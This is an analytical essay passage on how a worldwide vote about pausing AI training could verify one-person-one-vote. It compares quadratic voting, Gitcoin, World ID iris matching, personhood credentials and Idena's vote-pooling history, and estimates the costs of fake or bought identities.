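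Credentials must cost more under quadratic voting than under one-person-one-vote to deter an attacker from buying them. Suppose a company trails by 4 million votes and winning is worth $1 billion to it. Under one-person-one-vote, it needs 4 million extra credentials, so a price of $250 each would use up the gain. Under quadratic voting with credits sold at $1 each, the company can also buy more votes for each credential. By the formula above, credentials would then have to cost $15,625 each to use up the gain. At that price, the company's best plan would be to buy 32,000 credentials and cast 125 votes with each. Giving every person a fixed number of credits, with none for sale, would remove this difference.

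### Gitcoin's experience with fake donors

Gitcoin has been using a similar formula to share out real money among open-source projects since 2019. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, devised it with Zoë Hitzig and Weyl. Donors give to projects they like, and a common pool adds a subsidy. Before any scaling to fit the size of the pool, a project's total is

(√d₁ + √d₂ + … + √dₙ)²

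where d₁ to dₙ are the individual donations. A project with one donation of $100 receives $100 and no subsidy. A project with 100 donations of $1 receives $10,000, of which $9,900 is subsidy. The formula is meant to reward broad support, but the owner of a project can imitate broad support by sending $1 from each of 100 accounts.

Some people opened extra accounts for another reason, hoping to collect free tokens several times over. Crypto projects sometimes gave tokens to past Gitcoin donors, as Optimism did in 2022. Donations from the extra accounts still affected how Gitcoin divided the pool.

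Gitcoin worked with an engineering firm, BlockScience, on software to find these accounts. The software learned from human reviewers' judgments of a sample of accounts, and Gitcoin left donations from flagged accounts out of the subsidy calculation. Gitcoin's estimates of the share of donating accounts that were fake varied considerably between rounds and sometimes exceeded a tenth.

Gitcoin also changed the rules several times:

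- **Limits on pairs of donors.** The subsidy is a sum over pairs of donors to the same project, and 100 donors of $1 make 9,900 ordered pairs, each worth $1. Gitcoin reduced the amount for pairs who kept supporting the same projects, as accounts with one owner tend to do.
- **Bonuses for identity.** Donors who linked a phone number, a social media account or an identity service earned a larger subsidy for their projects.
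- **Passport.** From 2022 donors could collect "stamps", each a piece of evidence that they were a real and distinct person, and Gitcoin used their combined score to decide whether a donation counted.
- **Discounts for similar donors.** By 2024 Gitcoin was also reducing the subsidy from groups of donors whose past behaviour looked alike.

The limits on pairs and the discounts for similar donors don't require anyone to prove who they are, but they also penalise honest people who agree with one another. Members of a village association who all support its three projects look much like one person with many accounts. Bennett and colleagues say that people farm stamps, and that when a DAO's treasury holds millions of dollars, attackers can buy credentials for far less than they could gain.

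Gitcoin's method suits a fund better than a vote on AI. When Gitcoin removed a suspicious donation, the subsidy for one project shrank a little. In a close vote on whether to stop training the largest models, similar software could reverse the result by removing suspicious votes, and the losing side would have good reason to contest it.

### Two chambers

Another approach is to keep the token vote and the person vote separate. In *What do I think about biometric proof of personhood?* (2023), Buterin explained the appeal of checking for unique persons as a way to avoid both centralised control by a project's operators and domination by its wealthiest users.

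Optimism, which runs a network on top of Ethereum, is the best-known example. In its Token House, holders of its token, OP, vote in proportion to their holdings, usually through delegates. In its Citizens' House, each member has one vote and can't sell the membership. The first citizens joined by invitation, and their main job was to divide rewards among projects that had already proved useful. Optimism later let them veto software upgrades that the Token House had approved. In 2025 it began admitting blockchains and apps that use its software as citizens, alongside individual users.

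World, Altman's iris-scanning project, takes part in the Token House because its blockchain runs on Optimism's software. The World Foundation, which oversees the project, promised in its delegate statement to use no more than 9 percent of the voting supply. A four-person team decides how it votes.

GoodDollar, a project that pays a basic income in its own token, outlined a different version in *CoGov Weeks 7-9*, with a House of Alignment, which includes member projects, and a House of Citizenship. Proposals would pass unless somebody objected. Both houses would have a veto, and each person would have one vote on whether to use it.

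Bennett and colleagues recommend pairing a square-root chamber with a token-weighted one, because an attacker who wins the first with fake accounts still has to buy a majority in the second. This protects against an attacker who wants to pass a change, but not one who wants to block it. Suppose the first chamber instead votes by person, and swinging it costs $4,000 in fake accounts, while swinging the token chamber costs $20 million in tokens. If both must approve a change, an attacker needs $20,004,000 to force one through but only $4,000 to stop one that both chambers would have passed.

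The second chamber also does little against someone who already holds most of its votes. In the earlier example, where AI companies and their investors held 600 million of a billion tokens, they could reject a pause even if all 100 million people voted for it. If the ballot instead asked for permission to train above the set scale, and both chambers had to agree, the people could refuse and the companies' tokens couldn't override them. A two-chamber vote on AI would favour whichever option the ballot treated as the status quo, even more strongly than the protective threshold does.

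Bennett and colleagues also suggest an identity quorum, under which a proposal needs both enough token weight and yes votes from a minimum number of verified persons. Because the quorum counts only yes votes, fake accounts can't block a proposal by voting no, but a proposal can also meet the quorum even if more people oppose it than support it. In the example, the pause, with 48 million supporters, and permission to keep training, with 52 million, would both meet a quorum of 40 million.

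### World's unfinished plan

World has both a tradable token, WLD, and a digital identity meant to be limited to one per person. World ID's developer page *Voting platforms* recommends the identity for one-person-one-vote and for new kinds of voting, and says that votes can be anonymous and impossible to track across proposals.

An early edition of World's white paper, from when the project had issued just over two million identities, noted that the foundation's legal form allowed it to take instructions from token holders, World ID holders or both. The foundation would ask for proposals on how the two groups should interact. The white paper did not say how much weight each would have or what would happen if they disagreed, and it warned that handing over control without a well-tested plan would itself be a failure.

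Biometric Update's *World rebrand comes with governance shuffle, promise of decentralized ownership* quoted the foundation's legal commitment in October 2024. The board must make its best efforts to carry out a DAO's recommendations, subject to the directors' legal duties. This commitment is stronger than any ICANN or Facebook made to its commenters, but four directors would still judge what those duties allowed.

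The handover has been slow. In December 2023, Blania told Fortune (Schwartz, 2023) that the project would not publish a timeline because the people involved defined decentralisation differently. In May 2025, the foundation said it expected to reach the final stages by late 2026. Blockworks' *Worldchain Token Transparency Filing* shows that governance still ran through the foundation in October 2026.

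The distribution of WLD would matter a great deal in a token chamber. Protos' *Grayscale filing reveals 100 wallets hold 90% of Worldcoin* quotes the investment firm Grayscale's July 2026 application to list a fund holding WLD. Grayscale wrote that the 100 largest accounts held about 90 percent of the tokens in circulation, and described the planned voting mechanisms as "novel and untested at scale". The 90 percent figure probably exaggerates the concentration, because one of the accounts is the bridge that holds tokens on Ethereum for people who use them on World's own blockchain. Blockworks reports that verified individuals receive their WLD on that blockchain.

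Even so, the foundation keeps selling tokens to raise money. According to The Block's *World Foundation raises $52.5 million in WLD token sale with one-year lockup*, the July 2026 sale brought the project's total funding to about $492.5 million. If World creates a token chamber, buyers will be able to vote there in proportion to the tokens they bought, while the foundation's eventual rules will determine how much the equal votes of World ID holders count.

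## Establishing that each voter is one person

Giving equal votes to World ID holders, or to anyone else, means little unless somebody has checked the people behind the accounts. A check can try to establish four different things:

- The account belongs to a human being, and no program is posing as one.
- That human being has no other account in the same vote.
- That human being is entitled to vote, for instance because they are old enough.
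- That human being is a particular, named individual.

A method can show that a voter is human, who the voter is, or that the voter hasn't enrolled before, and still fail to show the others. A CAPTCHA tests at best whether a human is present. A passport names its holder, but a person may have two. In 2014 Giovanni di Lorenzo, the editor of the German weekly *Die Zeit*, said on television that he had voted twice in that year's European Parliament election, once as a German and once as an Italian. An iris scan can show that a person hasn't enrolled before, but it gives no name or age.

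Organisers of a worldwide vote need to establish that each voter is human, has only one account and is entitled to vote, but they don't need voters' names. Researchers use the term "proof of personhood" for any method of showing that an account belongs to a human who has no other account in the system. Organisers would still have to determine who is old enough to vote.

### State identity documents

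Governments have registered most of the world's people, so organisers could reach the most voters by accepting passports and national identity cards. The World Bank estimates that about 800 million people, many of them children, have no official proof of identity.

Cheap false documents can pass online checks. In *Personhood credentials*, Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) warned that AI tools can produce a realistic selfie of anyone with a matching driving licence, and that criminals can buy photographs of real people holding up their passports. In-person checks are harder to fool, but organisers would need staff in every country.

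Matching documents across borders is harder still. WorldDAO's *Solving PoP at Scale*, part of a copy of World's white paper, points out that people move and get new document numbers, and that personal details aren't distinctive enough to tell people apart. A system that compared such records would accept some people twice and turn others away as duplicates. World sells a rival method, but di Lorenzo's two votes suggest the problem exists even between two countries with good records.

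A government that wanted the 4 million extra votes in the example could also cheat by issuing documents to people who don't exist, and foreign organisers would struggle to notice. In a country the size of India, 4 million invented citizens would add only about 0.3 percent to the population.

Ordinary identity documents reveal far more than a vote requires. The European Union's digital identity wallet, a phone app that holds attestations signed by public authorities, lets people prove a single fact, such as citizenship, without showing their other details. Every member state has to offer one by the end of 2026. Estonia's older identity card lets people sign contracts online but, as Adler and colleagues note, isn't designed to hide which cardholder is acting. The wallet could protect privacy better, but the EU has only about 450 million people, a small share of the world's population.

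### Vouching networks

Organisers could instead ask people to vouch for one another. In BrightID, users confirm that they know each other, which produces a map of who has vouched for whom. An attacker can easily create a million accounts that all vouch for each other, but also needs real people to vouch for some of them. The fake accounts therefore tend to have only a few links to the rest of the map, and software can look for such clusters.

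Getting a false identity accepted is about as hard as fooling or bribing real members. However, a remote village whose people know few outsiders has few links to the rest of the map of who knows whom, just as a group of fake identities would, so the software may treat honest villagers as fakes. The map is also sensitive because a government could use it to find a dissident's friends.

Proof of Humanity requires applicants to provide a deposit and a public video in addition to being vouched for. Other members can challenge an applicant they think is fake or already registered, and they win the deposit if they are right. This process has become less reliable because convincing videos of invented people are now easier to make.

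### Gatherings in person

Ford, the critic of token-weighted voting, proposed "pseudonym parties" with Jacob Strauss in 2008. People come to a meeting place before a deadline, when the organisers close the entrance. Each person then receives one credential on the way out, without giving a name. All sites meet at the same time, so nobody can collect credentials at two of them.

The method meets the conditions that Douceur thought unrealistic for computers. Everyone has the same resource, one body, and everyone takes the test at the same time. To get 4 million extra credentials, an attacker would have to bring 4 million people who would otherwise have stayed away, or corrupt the staff at many sites. Observers can guard against dishonest staff by counting people at the exits and publishing the totals.

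Encointer, a project that issues local digital currencies, uses much smaller meetings. It assigns participants at random to groups, whose members confirm with their phones that the others are present. Meetings start at local solar noon, and the sites are far enough apart that nobody can travel from one to the next in time. Random assignment makes it hard for a gang to fill a group and vouch for absent friends. (Another network, Idena, replaces the meeting with online puzzles that everybody solves at the same hour.)

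Neither proposal requires trust in a government or a biometric company, but both demand a lot from voters. With 1,000 people at each site, 100 million voters would need 100,000 sites. Nurses on shift, people caring for small children, prisoners and many disabled people would miss the appointment. In some countries the police would break up the meeting or photograph everyone who came.

### Personhood credentials

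A personhood credential is a digital certificate that lets its holder show a website that they are a real person without revealing anything else. Adler and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, Microsoft, universities and non-profits, wanted several kinds of issuer to be able to offer one. A tax office, for example, could issue a credential to each taxpayer but could not trace its use.

The issuer must give each person at most one credential. To limit the use of stolen or transferred credentials, it must also make them expire or require holders to verify themselves again periodically. The other requirement is unlinkable pseudonymity, which means that the holder appears under a different pseudonym at each website. Neither the websites nor the issuer can connect those pseudonyms, even if they pool their records.

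Adler and colleagues said AI systems couldn't pass as people offline or break modern cryptography, and the proposal relies on both limits. Enrolment has to include a step such as appearing in person to keep AI systems out, and the cryptography keeps a program from forging a credential afterwards.

Each issuer gives a person only one credential, but the same person can get credentials from several issuers. Adler and colleagues favour having several issuers, because people could choose one they trust and no single body would control access. A forum can keep out spam even if one person has five accounts, but an election needs each person to have one vote. If an election accepted credentials from five issuers, a million people who enrolled with all of them could cast 4 million extra votes, enough to tie the example vote. Organisers could accept only one issuer, which would give it enormous power,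 or make the issuers compare their records, which would put privacy at risk. The paper was mainly about deception online, and Adler and colleagues avoided the term "proof of personhood" partly because projects that use it often aim for worldwide uniqueness.

### An anonymous vote, step by step

A voting system has to keep voters anonymous and still detect anyone who votes twice. *SmartphoneDemocracy* (Jóźwik and Pouwelse, 2025) presents a design that does both for yes-or-no votes, using the EU's digital identity wallet.

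1. The organisers publish the question, an election number and a key with which anyone can encrypt a vote. They split the matching decryption key among many people, so that a set number of them must cooperate to use it.
2. Mira's wallet sends an attestation signed by her government to the Verifier, a server that checks eligibility. The Verifier combines her personal identifier with the election number and puts them through a hash function, which turns any input into a code that can't be reversed. If the code is already in its private records, Mira has registered before, and the Verifier refuses her.
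3. Otherwise, the Verifier generates a long random secret, signs it together with the election number and sends it to Mira's phone. This is her voting credential.
4. Her phone publishes a commitment, a scrambled form of the secret that fixes its value without revealing it. It adds a proof that the Verifier signed the secret. Other voters' phones check the proof and add the commitment to a public list of eligible voters.
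5. To vote, Mira's phone encrypts her yes or no and computes her nullifier, a code derived from her secret and the election number:

   nullifier = H(secret, election number)

When a voter named Mira casts a ballot, her phone hashes her secret together with the election number to produce a code called a nullifier. It also builds a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces others that a statement is true without revealing anything more. The proof shows that Mira knows the secret behind one of the commitments on the voter list, but not which one. It also shows that she computed the nullifier correctly and that her encrypted vote is a valid yes or no. The phone publishes the encrypted vote, the nullifier and the proof. Other phones check the proof and accept the vote if nobody has used that nullifier before. If Mira tries to vote again, her phone produces the same nullifier and the other phones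 reject the vote. Her nullifier in a later election will be different, so nobody can use it to connect the two ballots. When voting ends, anyone can add up the encrypted votes without decrypting them, and the key holders together decrypt only the total.

The Verifier is the weak point because it created Mira's secret and therefore knows it. It can compute her nullifier, find her ballot in the public record, and learn that she voted, but not how she voted unless enough key holders help it. As the design is written, it could also vote in her place, and the phones would then reject her own ballot as the duplicate. Jóźwik and Pouwelse call their reliance on a single Verifier a temporary compromise and suggest moving the check for duplicates to a public blockchain. A fuller remedy would be to have Mira's phone choose the secret and the Verifier sign it without seeing it, a technique called blind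 signing.

Blind signing wouldn't stop a dishonest Verifier from issuing credentials to 4 million invented people. Their proofs would be valid, because a proof only shows that the Verifier signed a secret, not that the secret belongs to a real person.

Jóźwik and Pouwelse tested parts of the system on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, which took less than a second to build a voting proof. They only partly implemented registration, and they designed the vote counting but did not build it. They estimated that an election with a million voters would produce about 2.4 gigabytes of data, which a phone can store. At the same rate, 100 million voters would produce 240 gigabytes. If a phone needed 2 to 10 milliseconds to check each voting proof, it would take between two and twelve days to check them all. Most phones would have to rely on someone else's checks, so voters would again have to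 trust a few large operators.

### How World looks for duplicates

World is the best-known attempt to prove personhood without state documents. To join, according to Citation Needed, a person installs World's app, finds an Orb and lets it scan their irises. The Orb is a spherical camera developed by Tools for Humanity, the company behind World. It photographs the face and eyes and produces an iris code, a string of ones and zeros that describes the texture of the iris. According to Tools for Humanity's *Biometric Data Retention Policy* (2026), the company then anonymises this code.

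The Orb also has to check that it is scanning a live person. According to WorldDAO's *The Orb*, the device looks for fakes while taking pictures, and an internal team tries to defeat it. The same page acknowledges that no hardware can be perfectly secure.

Two photographs of one eye never produce exactly the same code, because the light, focus and eyelids vary. The system therefore can't look a code up in a list, as the Verifier does with Mira's identifier, and has to measure how similar the new code is to every stored one. *Large-Scale MPC* (2024) describes the check. A code has 12,800 bits, and a mask marks the unreliable ones. The system counts the remaining bits on which two codes differ and divides by the number of bits it compared. If the result is below a fixed threshold, the codes come from the same eye, and the newcomer has enrolled before.

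The iris codes of two different eyes differ in about half their bits. *Understanding Biometric Entropy and Iris Capacity*, by Daugman, the Cambridge computer scientist who developed the iris code, estimates that his 2,048-bit version carries as much randomness as 245 coin tosses. The chance of getting heads in fewer than 30 percent of 245 tosses is below one in a billion. A system can therefore accept two codes as the same eye when they differ in up to about 30 percent of their bits, which allows for poor photographs while matching few strangers by mistake.

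The system has to keep some data about each person for as long as it needs to recognise them. Tools for Humanity at first compared the codes on its own server, according to WorldDAO's *Biometric Uniqueness Service*. World has since switched to multi-party computation, in which several organisations hold random-looking fragments of the data and together work out whether there is a match, without any of them seeing a whole code. Biometric Update's *World, Trust Stamp each unveil biometric MPC partnerships* reported that Nethermind, a blockchain engineering company, stored the data and ran the check with the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg, the South Korean institute KAIST and a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley. Neither Tools for Humanity nor the World Foundation runs any of these computers. Users have to trust the organisations holding the fragments not to combine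 them.

### The scaling problem

The larger the database, the more chances each newcomer has of resembling a stranger. If two different people match by chance with probability p, and N people have already enrolled, the probability that the system wrongly refuses a newcomer is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

Suppose p, the chance that the system mistakes a newcomer for any given enrolled person, is one in 10 billion. With 18 million people enrolled, the system would wrongly refuse about 0.2 percent of newcomers. With 8 billion enrolled, it would wrongly refuse about 55 percent, and would already have turned away more than 2 billion people. Enrolling an electorate of 100 million would wrongly exclude about half a million people.

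The error rates World cites for one eye are worse than that. WorldDAO's *Biometrics* compares three systems. Daugman's system wrongly matched two strangers with a probability of 1.1 in 10 million and failed to recognise the same eye 0.014 percent of the time. World reports that its own algorithm came close to these rates outside the laboratory. A system from the Japanese company NEC wrongly matched strangers less often, once in 100 million comparisons, but failed to recognise the same eye 4.5 percent of the time.

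The answer World gives is to treat newcomers as duplicates only if both eyes match. A person's two irises are almost completely independent, so the chance that a stranger matches on both is roughly the one-eye rate squared. For Daugman's system, the formula gives:

| Rule for calling someone a duplicate | Chance that two strangers match | Newcomers refused among 18 million | Newcomers refused among 8 billion |
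|---|---|---|---|
| One eye checked | 1.1 in 10 million | 86% | nearly 100% |
| Either eye matches | 2.2 in 10 million | 98% | nearly 100% |
| Both eyes match | 1.2 in 100 trillion | 0.00002% | 0.01% |

Under the last rule, enrolling 8 billion people would produce about 390,000 wrongful refusals, assuming the one-eye error rate that Daugman reported for his own system.

Another way to reduce false matches, according to Daugman, is to lower the share of bits that may differ in a match. In his calculations, each percentage point makes false matches almost ten times rarer. US government researchers confirmed the trend by comparing 3.9 million iris images with 315,000 from a separate population, 1.2 trillion comparisons in all. At a threshold of 29 percent, one eye gives the one-in-10-billion figure used above. Daugman calculates that using both eyes would probably produce no false matches even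 among 12 billion people. He notes that India's identity programme checked uniqueness by comparing each applicant with everyone already enrolled, in a population of 1.4 billion. Faces would not work for this purpose, because a good face recognition system would probably confuse at least one pair in a group of 38 people.

The errors would be more common in some groups than in others. Daugman found that West African irises have a coarser texture and carry less randomness than northern European ones. His figures imply that, at a single threshold, two strangers from the groups with the least randomness would match by chance nearly 60 times as often as two from the groups with the most. If organisers checked only one eye, Africans would probably make up a disproportionate share of those refused. Checking both eyes makes the risk negligible for every group on Daugman's figures, though the higher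 error rate that World cites leaves a smaller margin of safety.

Requiring both eyes to match also helps cheats, since someone returning for a second identity has to make only one eye look different. If the system misses 0.014 percent of matches with one eye, about 0.028 percent of repeat visitors will get through. An attacker relying on missed matches would need more than 14 billion visits to an Orb to collect 4 million extra identities. In a 2013 test by NIST, the US standards institute, on a database of 1.6 million people, the best systems missed just under 1.5 percent of matches with one eye and half as many with both. At the two-eye rate, the attacker would still need over 500 million visits. Buying people's credentials or corrupting the Orbs would be much easier.

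### Where World operates, and who controls it

In April 2026, MPost's *Introducing The New World ID* reported that close to 18 million people in about 160 countries had verified at an Orb. That is roughly 0.2 percent of humanity, and about 2 percent of the billion users that World wants, as Thubron pointed out in *Sam Altman's iris-scanning World project wants a billion users*. Because people have to visit an Orb, who gets verified depends heavily on where the company has placed its devices. At its average pace since late 2023, World would reach 100 million verified people in about 2038.

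Regulators have also affected where people can enrol. Biometric Update's *World ID makes case for enterprise-scale authentication, but some aren’t buying it* lists Spain, Germany, Brazil, Hong Kong, Portugal, Kenya and South Korea as places that have banned World or taken enforcement action. Thubron adds Indonesia. These measures differ a good deal. Spain and Portugal ordered temporary suspensions in March 2024, each for about three months, and South Korea imposed a fine that September. Other decisions had no end date:

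- Hong Kong's privacy commissioner ordered World to stop collecting iris and face images there in May 2024.
- The Bavarian data protection authority, which supervised World for the EU, ordered it in December 2024 to give users a proper way to delete their iris data. World appealed.
- Brazil's regulator prohibited payments for iris scans in January 2025.
- Kenya's High Court ordered World in May 2025 to delete the biometric data it had collected in the country.

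The Bavarian order touches on a conflict that any such system would face. European law gives people a right to have their personal data erased, but once it is erased, the system can't detect that they have enrolled before. Someone could vote, have their code deleted, enrol again and vote a second time. World argues that anonymised fragments are no longer personal data. Organisers could avoid the conflict by refusing deletions, or new enrolments, until voting had ended.

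Tools for Humanity still develops the Orb, although it no longer runs the duplicate check. Buterin argued in his 2023 essay on biometric proof of personhood that outsiders can't confirm that an Orb has no hidden function, so whoever makes the devices could in principle create any number of fake identities. The duplicate check would not prevent this, because a dishonest Orb could submit a different invented iris each time. A thousand such Orbs, each adding 11 identities a day, could create 4 million in a year while appearing to do ordinary business. Independent inspection of randomly chosen Orbs would make this fraud riskier for the maker, as would allowing other manufacturers.

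World says its latest version uses one-time codes so that websites can't link a person's visits to each other. An election would need a code, or nullifier, that stayed the same throughout the vote. World also promotes the credential as a way to show that a human is behind an AI agent. An Orb scan doesn't stop people from reselling their World IDs afterwards.

### Does private biometric identity replace something worse?

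Critics' main objection is that people can't change their irises after a data leak as they could a password. The Institute for National Strategic Studies' *The Orb's Eye* calls Tools for Humanity's control of the data a "singular global point of failure". It also warns that hostile states could use devices like the Orb to collect biometric data on soldiers and diplomats. The objection about control of the data is weaker now that four other organisations run the duplicate check, but it still applies to the devices.

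Matt Moynahan, who runs the deepfake-protection company GetReal Security, criticizes how World recruited its users. Biometric Update quotes him as saying that World was built to issue identities "in exchange for cryptocurrency", and that companies don't face the same threats as a 19-year-old in Nairobi who signs up for $40 in tokens. World's products may compete with his company's. But his point about payment matters for a vote, because $40 attracts poor people far more than rich ones, and some of those it attracts may care little about what happens to the identity afterwards.

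Adrian Ludwig, who speaks for World, told Freethink that World ID reduces the risk to privacy because individual sites no longer need to keep so much information about their users to fight fraud. Adler and colleagues, who didn't endorse any particular system, made a related argument about governments. They argued that if AI-driven deception becomes unmanageable and nothing better is available, institutions may adopt systems that link a person's legal identity to everything they do online. They cited a Chinese proposal for a national system linking online activity to legal identities.

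This defence depends on whether websites stop collecting the data they collect now. A site that asks for a World ID and still tracks its visitors increases surveillance. In a functioning democracy, the organisers of a vote could use the existing electoral register, and an iris database would give voters little extra privacy. The defence is much stronger where people are afraid to let their government know they are voting, though a government that wants to keep its citizens out of a vote can also ban the Orbs.

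### Who would be missing from the example vote

Suppose the 100 million voters in the example were a cross-section of the world's 8 billion people, and the organisers then required one of these methods. The figures below are rough, partly because they include children.

| Method | Missing from 100 million | Mostly |
|---|---|---|
| State identity documents | about 10 million | Poor and rural people, refugees and stateless people |
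| EU wallet, if everyone in the EU had one | about 94 million | Everyone outside the EU |
| World ID at its present size | about 99.8 million | Anyone who has not visited an Orb |
| Vouching networks at their present size | nearly all | Anyone who knows no members |
| Simultaneous gatherings | 20 million, if one person in five could not come | Shift workers, carers, disabled people and prisoners |

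The figure for gatherings is an assumption, since nobody has tried the method on a large scale. Any method that needs a phone or a computer would also exclude people who are offline. The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, estimated that 2.2 billion people were offline in 2025. The same share of the 100 million voters would be about 27 million people.

These gaps matter more if the missing people would have voted differently from everyone else. In the full vote, the pause loses by 48 million to 52 million. If the organisers accept only state documents, 10 million people drop out, and 7 million of them would have voted no, the result is a tie. If 27 million people are offline, the result is a tie when about 57 percent of them would have voted no. In both cases, the count no longer matches what the 100 million people want, even though every voter has proved that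 they are one person.

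## Real people whose votes someone else controls

A voter who has proved they are a unique person may still cast a vote that someone else chose. Even a perfect uniqueness check would accept a vote cast with a credential its owner has sold, or the vote of a woman whose husband stands over her as she votes.

### Fake, rented and persuaded votes

A rented identity belongs to a real person whose vote someone else controls by paying or pressuring them, while a fake identity has no separate person behind it. In the example vote, 4 million rented supporters of the pause would add as many votes as 4 million fake ones, but an iris scan or a pseudonym party would keep out only the fake ones.

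Honest persuasion also changes results. If a campaign persuaded 2 million opponents of the pause to support it, the vote would be tied, and nobody could fairly complain. A party that instructs its members comes closer to controlling their votes. A member who follows the instruction because she trusts the party is using a shortcut, as most voters do. If the party can check her ballot and punish her for disobeying, she is no longer choosing freely. A useful test is whether she could vote the other way without being punished.

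That test assumes the person knows they have a vote, which wasn't always true in the best-documented case.

### How Idena filled with hidden pools

Idena is a blockchain whose founders wanted every person to have one account, one vote and an equal reward. *Compressed to 0*, by Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, covers its history from its launch in August 2019 to a crisis in May 2022. Nikulin is a founder of Idena, and he and Berman held its token, which makes their unflattering account more credible.

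Newcomers needed an invitation and had to pass online tests, which all participants took at the same moment every one to three weeks. Each participant had two minutes to solve six puzzles, built from photographs that made a sensible story in one order and no sense in another. People gained the right to vote after passing two tests, and an account that kept missing tests eventually lost its status. A few quick people could run two accounts, or very rarely three, but bots failed to create any accounts during the study period.

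Idena also made accounts hard to sell. It locked a fifth of each account's rewards as a stake, which anyone with the account's private key could withdraw by closing the account. A seller could therefore keep a copy of the key and withdraw the stake after the buyer had paid.

The Idena network grew to more than 6,000 accounts in its first 18 months. Then its developers noticed groups of accounts sending their rewards to the same address at the same time, from which the money went to exchanges. They also found altered copies of Idena's software that hid the private key from the person taking the test. In December 2020, a Russian operator admitted to running a "human pool" of over 500 people, whom he paid in local currency to take the tests or to find others who would.

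Ohlhaver and colleagues call operators who control other people's accounts puppeteers. Some participants never knew their account had a key. Others had seen the key but didn't understand what it was for. An Egyptian operator shared a video of children taking part, though it is unclear whether he paid them or they thought it was a game.

Idena first tried to warn participants by putting its web address on the test images, but this rarely worked. In March 2021 it began letting accounts join declared pools. An operator could then run one computer, or node, for the whole pool instead of one for each account, and no longer needed participants' keys to do so. In return, each pool had only one vote, however many accounts it contained.

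Pools came into the open and grew quickly. Between June 2021 and May 2022, accounts outside any pool fell from 62 to 27 percent of the network, which peaked at 15,778 accounts. The figures for 7 May 2022 show how far rewards and votes had diverged:

| Kind of account | Share of accounts | Share of rewards | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside any pool | 27% | 18% | about 89% |
| In pools of more than 15 | 61% | 70% | about 2.4% |

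Smaller pools, probably families and friends in many cases, held the rest.

Ohlhaver and colleagues then examined all 31 pools that had ever contained more than 100 accounts. In each pool, accounts had made transactions simultaneously or one after another, which suggested that a single operator still had their keys. Payments between pools showed that some shared an operator, so the 31 pools belonged to 23 entities. In May 2022 these entities controlled at least 40 percent of Idena's accounts and the distribution of about 48 percent of its rewards. Three of them controlled about 19 percent of accounts and 24 percent of rewards.

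Someone else's access to a key doesn't prove that its owner was a puppet, since some people may have knowingly handed over their keys to avoid looking after them. Ohlhaver and colleagues think this is unlikely on such a scale, because nobody advertised a key-keeping service and no participants seem to have complained about one. Two large operators, with about 14 percent of accounts between them, also confirmed that they paid people to take the tests. The estimate of 40 percent leaves out 84 medium-sized pools, many of which may have worked in the same way.

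By May 2022, large operators were selling their rewards immediately, which put downward pressure on the token's price. Participants outside the pools were wary of staying in a network that puppeteers dominated. If they left, operators could have split their pools back into single accounts, each with its own vote, and perhaps seized control.

They didn't get that far, because declared pools had so few votes. Independent participants held 27 percent of accounts but most of the votes, so they were able to change the rules. Idena adopted what Ohlhaver and colleagues call sublinear identity staking, a compromise between rewarding people equally and rewarding them for the tokens they lock up, in which each extra token adds less to the reward. The new rules made puppeteering less attractive, and two of the three largest networks of pools later disappeared. But Idena had to give up part of its original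 aim, because rewarding every person equally had made people worth renting.

### Would pools form without a reward?

Ohlhaver and colleagues use a simple formula to explain why pools did better than individuals. Let a be the number of accounts in a pool, c the reward for passing a test, m the reward for running a node, t the cost of a participant's time and n the cost of the node. Before Idena allowed declared pools, an operator's profit was

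a × (c + m − t − n)

Afterwards, one node served the whole pool, and the profit was

a × (c + m − t) − n

Suppose each account earns $14 per round, the participant's time costs $2 and a node costs $3. Someone on their own nets $9. A declared pool of 100 accounts sharing one node nets $1,197, or almost $12 per account.

The first formula gives a pool no advantage over separate individuals, yet pools were already spreading before March 2021. Their early advantage must have come from work the formula leaves out, such as altering the software and turning tokens into local money, which an operator has to organise only once. High rewards relative to local wages also helped. Two large operators recruited in Indonesia and Russia, where Ohlhaver and colleagues put the median hourly wage at about $0.72 and $2.18 respectively. A typical account earned $14 per round for perhaps half an hour's work.

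In a vote that pays nothing, c and m are zero, so every extra account loses money and nobody would build a pool for income. A pool would need a backer who cared enough about the result to pay for it. Larger pools would still cost less per vote, because they would spread the cost of recruiters and software over more people, but the votes would be worthless unless there were enough of them to change the outcome. Pools would therefore tend to have rich backers and appear before close votes, and they would be rarer than in Idena.

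Pools of bought votes would also be harder to find. Idena's operators declared their pools because it saved them money. A vote buyer would want each account to look independent, so organisers couldn't limit the pool to one vote.

Pools of controlled accounts built up in a system that pays people could also be used in a vote that doesn't. World gives tokens to people who enrol. An operator who already controlled thousands of accounts for the tokens could sell their votes too, having covered the cost of recruitment.

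### World IDs for sale

World has had trouble with people reselling its credentials. Ohlhaver and colleagues cite a May 2023 CoinDesk report about sellers on Chinese social media and e-commerce sites who offered verified credentials for World's app, taken from people in developing countries such as Cambodia and Kenya. A July 2023 Blockworks article mentioned an alleged price of $30 at one point. Both accounts are from the project's early days, but few other figures exist for the black-market price of a proof of personhood.

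World proposed two countermeasures in its white paper. The first was to let people return to an Orb for a new World ID, which would cancel the old one. A buyer would then risk losing the ID if the seller changed their mind or wanted to sell it again. As of December 2023, World had not introduced this but described it as a priority for 2024. The second was to have the phone compare the user's face with that of the person who had enrolled. World conceded that a phone controlled by an attacker might not run the right program or use a genuine camera image.

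If people can re-register during an election, one person's credentials can be used to vote twice. In the anonymous voting scheme described earlier, a voter's nullifier comes from her secret. If Mira sells her credential, lets the buyer vote and then registers again with a new secret, she gets a new nullifier and can cast a second vote. To prevent this, the organisers would have to cancel the first vote, which means linking it to her, or stop re-registration when voting opens. If they stop it, buyers know the date after which a seller can't go back on the deal.

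Face checks might only change what people sell. After Idena made buying accounts risky, operators paid people for their time instead. If World checked a voter's face before each ballot, a buyer could pay the voter to hold up the phone and let someone else cast the vote.

### What it would cost to reverse the example vote

A tie in the example vote takes 4 million extra votes or 2 million switched ones. At $30 for each World ID, and with CAPTCHA-protected accounts for comparison, the costs are:

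| Method | Identities needed for a tie | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fake accounts that only have to pass a CAPTCHA | 4 million | $4,000 |
| World IDs bought from people who would have voted no | 2 million | $60 million |
| World IDs bought from voters at random | about 3.85 million | about $115 million |
| World IDs bought from people who would not have voted | 4 million | $120 million |

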